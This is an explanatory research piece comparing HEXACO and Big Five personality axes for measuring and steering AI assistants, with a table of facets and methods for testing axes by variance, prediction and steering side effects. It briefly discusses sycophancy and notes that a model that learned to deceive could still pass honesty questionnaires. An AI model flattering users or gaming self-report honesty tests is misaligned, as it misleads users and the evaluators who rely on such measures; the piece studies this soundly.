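HEXACO keeps most of the Big Five but has six traits. *Big-Five, MPTI, Eysenck or HEXACO* (2021) lists the facets of each trait, and *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025) compares the traits with the Big Five:

| HEXACO trait | Facets | Compared with the Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance, modesty | A new trait |
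| Emotionality | Fearfulness, anxiety, dependence, sentimentality | Replaces neuroticism and adds attachment to others |
| Extraversion | Social self-esteem, social boldness, sociability, liveliness | Similar |
| Agreeableness | Forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility, patience | More about patience and forgiveness |
| Conscientiousness | Organisation, diligence, perfectionism, prudence | Similar |
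| Openness | Aesthetic appreciation, inquisitiveness, creativity, unconventionality | Similar |

Honesty-humility measures whether someone refrains from deceiving or exploiting others. A typical statement is "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large." Big Five questionnaires often put sincerity and modesty under agreeableness, together with warmth. A patient, friendly salesman who lies about the product could score high on agreeableness and low on honesty-humility in HEXACO, but would score somewhere in the middle on Big Five agreeableness.

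The distinction between friendliness and honesty matters for assistants because a sycophantic reply is friendly but insincere. *Measure what Matters* (2025) uses HEXACO for its model personas partly because high honesty-humility often predicts ethical decisions in people. However, treating honesty-humility as a separate trait doesn't guarantee that its vector will be separate from those for other behaviours. Jain and colleagues' sycophancy vector overlapped with the one for honesty-humility.

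Asking a model about its honesty is a weak test, because a model that has learned to sound honest, or to deceive, will reject a bribe on a questionnaire. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) reports honesty-humility scores between 3.85 and 4.91 out of 5 for seven now-outdated models, compared with a human average of 3.30. GPT-4 scored 3.85 there, but between 4.30 and 4.69 in *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024). The later paper suggests that developers may have caused the high scores by making the model more pleasant to use.

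A trait's share of the variance between assistants is a poor guide to its importance. If nearly all assistants claim to be honest, honesty will account for little of the variance and may not appear as a factor, but it would still matter a great deal if one model were an exception.

### How to compare sets of axes

Variance explained is still a useful first test. For any set of axes, a researcher can calculate

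share explained = variance of the part of the data that lies in the space of the axes / total variance

The published figures can't be compared. Contreras's 31.2% is for answers to 240 statements, while the 74.3% from Suh and colleagues is for word probabilities in stories with five built-in traits. A fair comparison would apply each set of axes to the same new data, use the same number of axes from each, and include randomly chosen axes as a baseline.

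Explained variance and the accuracy of linear predictions can't distinguish between two sets of axes that span the same space. Suppose all the data lie on a plane, with warmth along (1, 0) and talkativeness along (0, 1). Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Either pair accounts for all of the variance, and a linear prediction that uses both scores is equally accurate with either pair. These measures can show that a space leaves something out, but placing the axes within it requires other criteria.

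To test prediction, a researcher would pick a behaviour that wasn't used to build either set, such as apologising for a correct answer, and measure how well the scores predict it. The test has to use models or conversations that weren't used to fit the prediction, because otherwise even five random scores would account for about 21% (5/24) of the variance among 25 models. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting even a single correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Conversations are much easier to collect than models, so the test is more practical within one model.

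Contreras has released the data, including both questionnaires and the rated replies for the same 25 models. These data would allow a rough first comparison, but the raters scored the replies on the five new factors, which puts the Big Five at a disadvantage.

Control depends on the choice of axes. To test a set, a researcher would steer along one axis at a time and compare the intended change with the side effects. When Bhandari and colleagues set their five directions at right angles to each other, the intended changes in Llama 3 8B were only about 1.4 times as large as the unintended ones. Another set of axes could get a better ratio just because its tests are less sensitive to side effects. Researchers should therefore test every set on the same list of behaviours, including ones that none of its axes is named after, and have people rate at least some of the replies.

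Besides having low leakage, the axes need to control behaviours that developers want to change. Controls for sentence length, exclamation marks and bullet points might hardly interfere with one another, but they wouldn't help a developer who wants the model to stop flattering its users.
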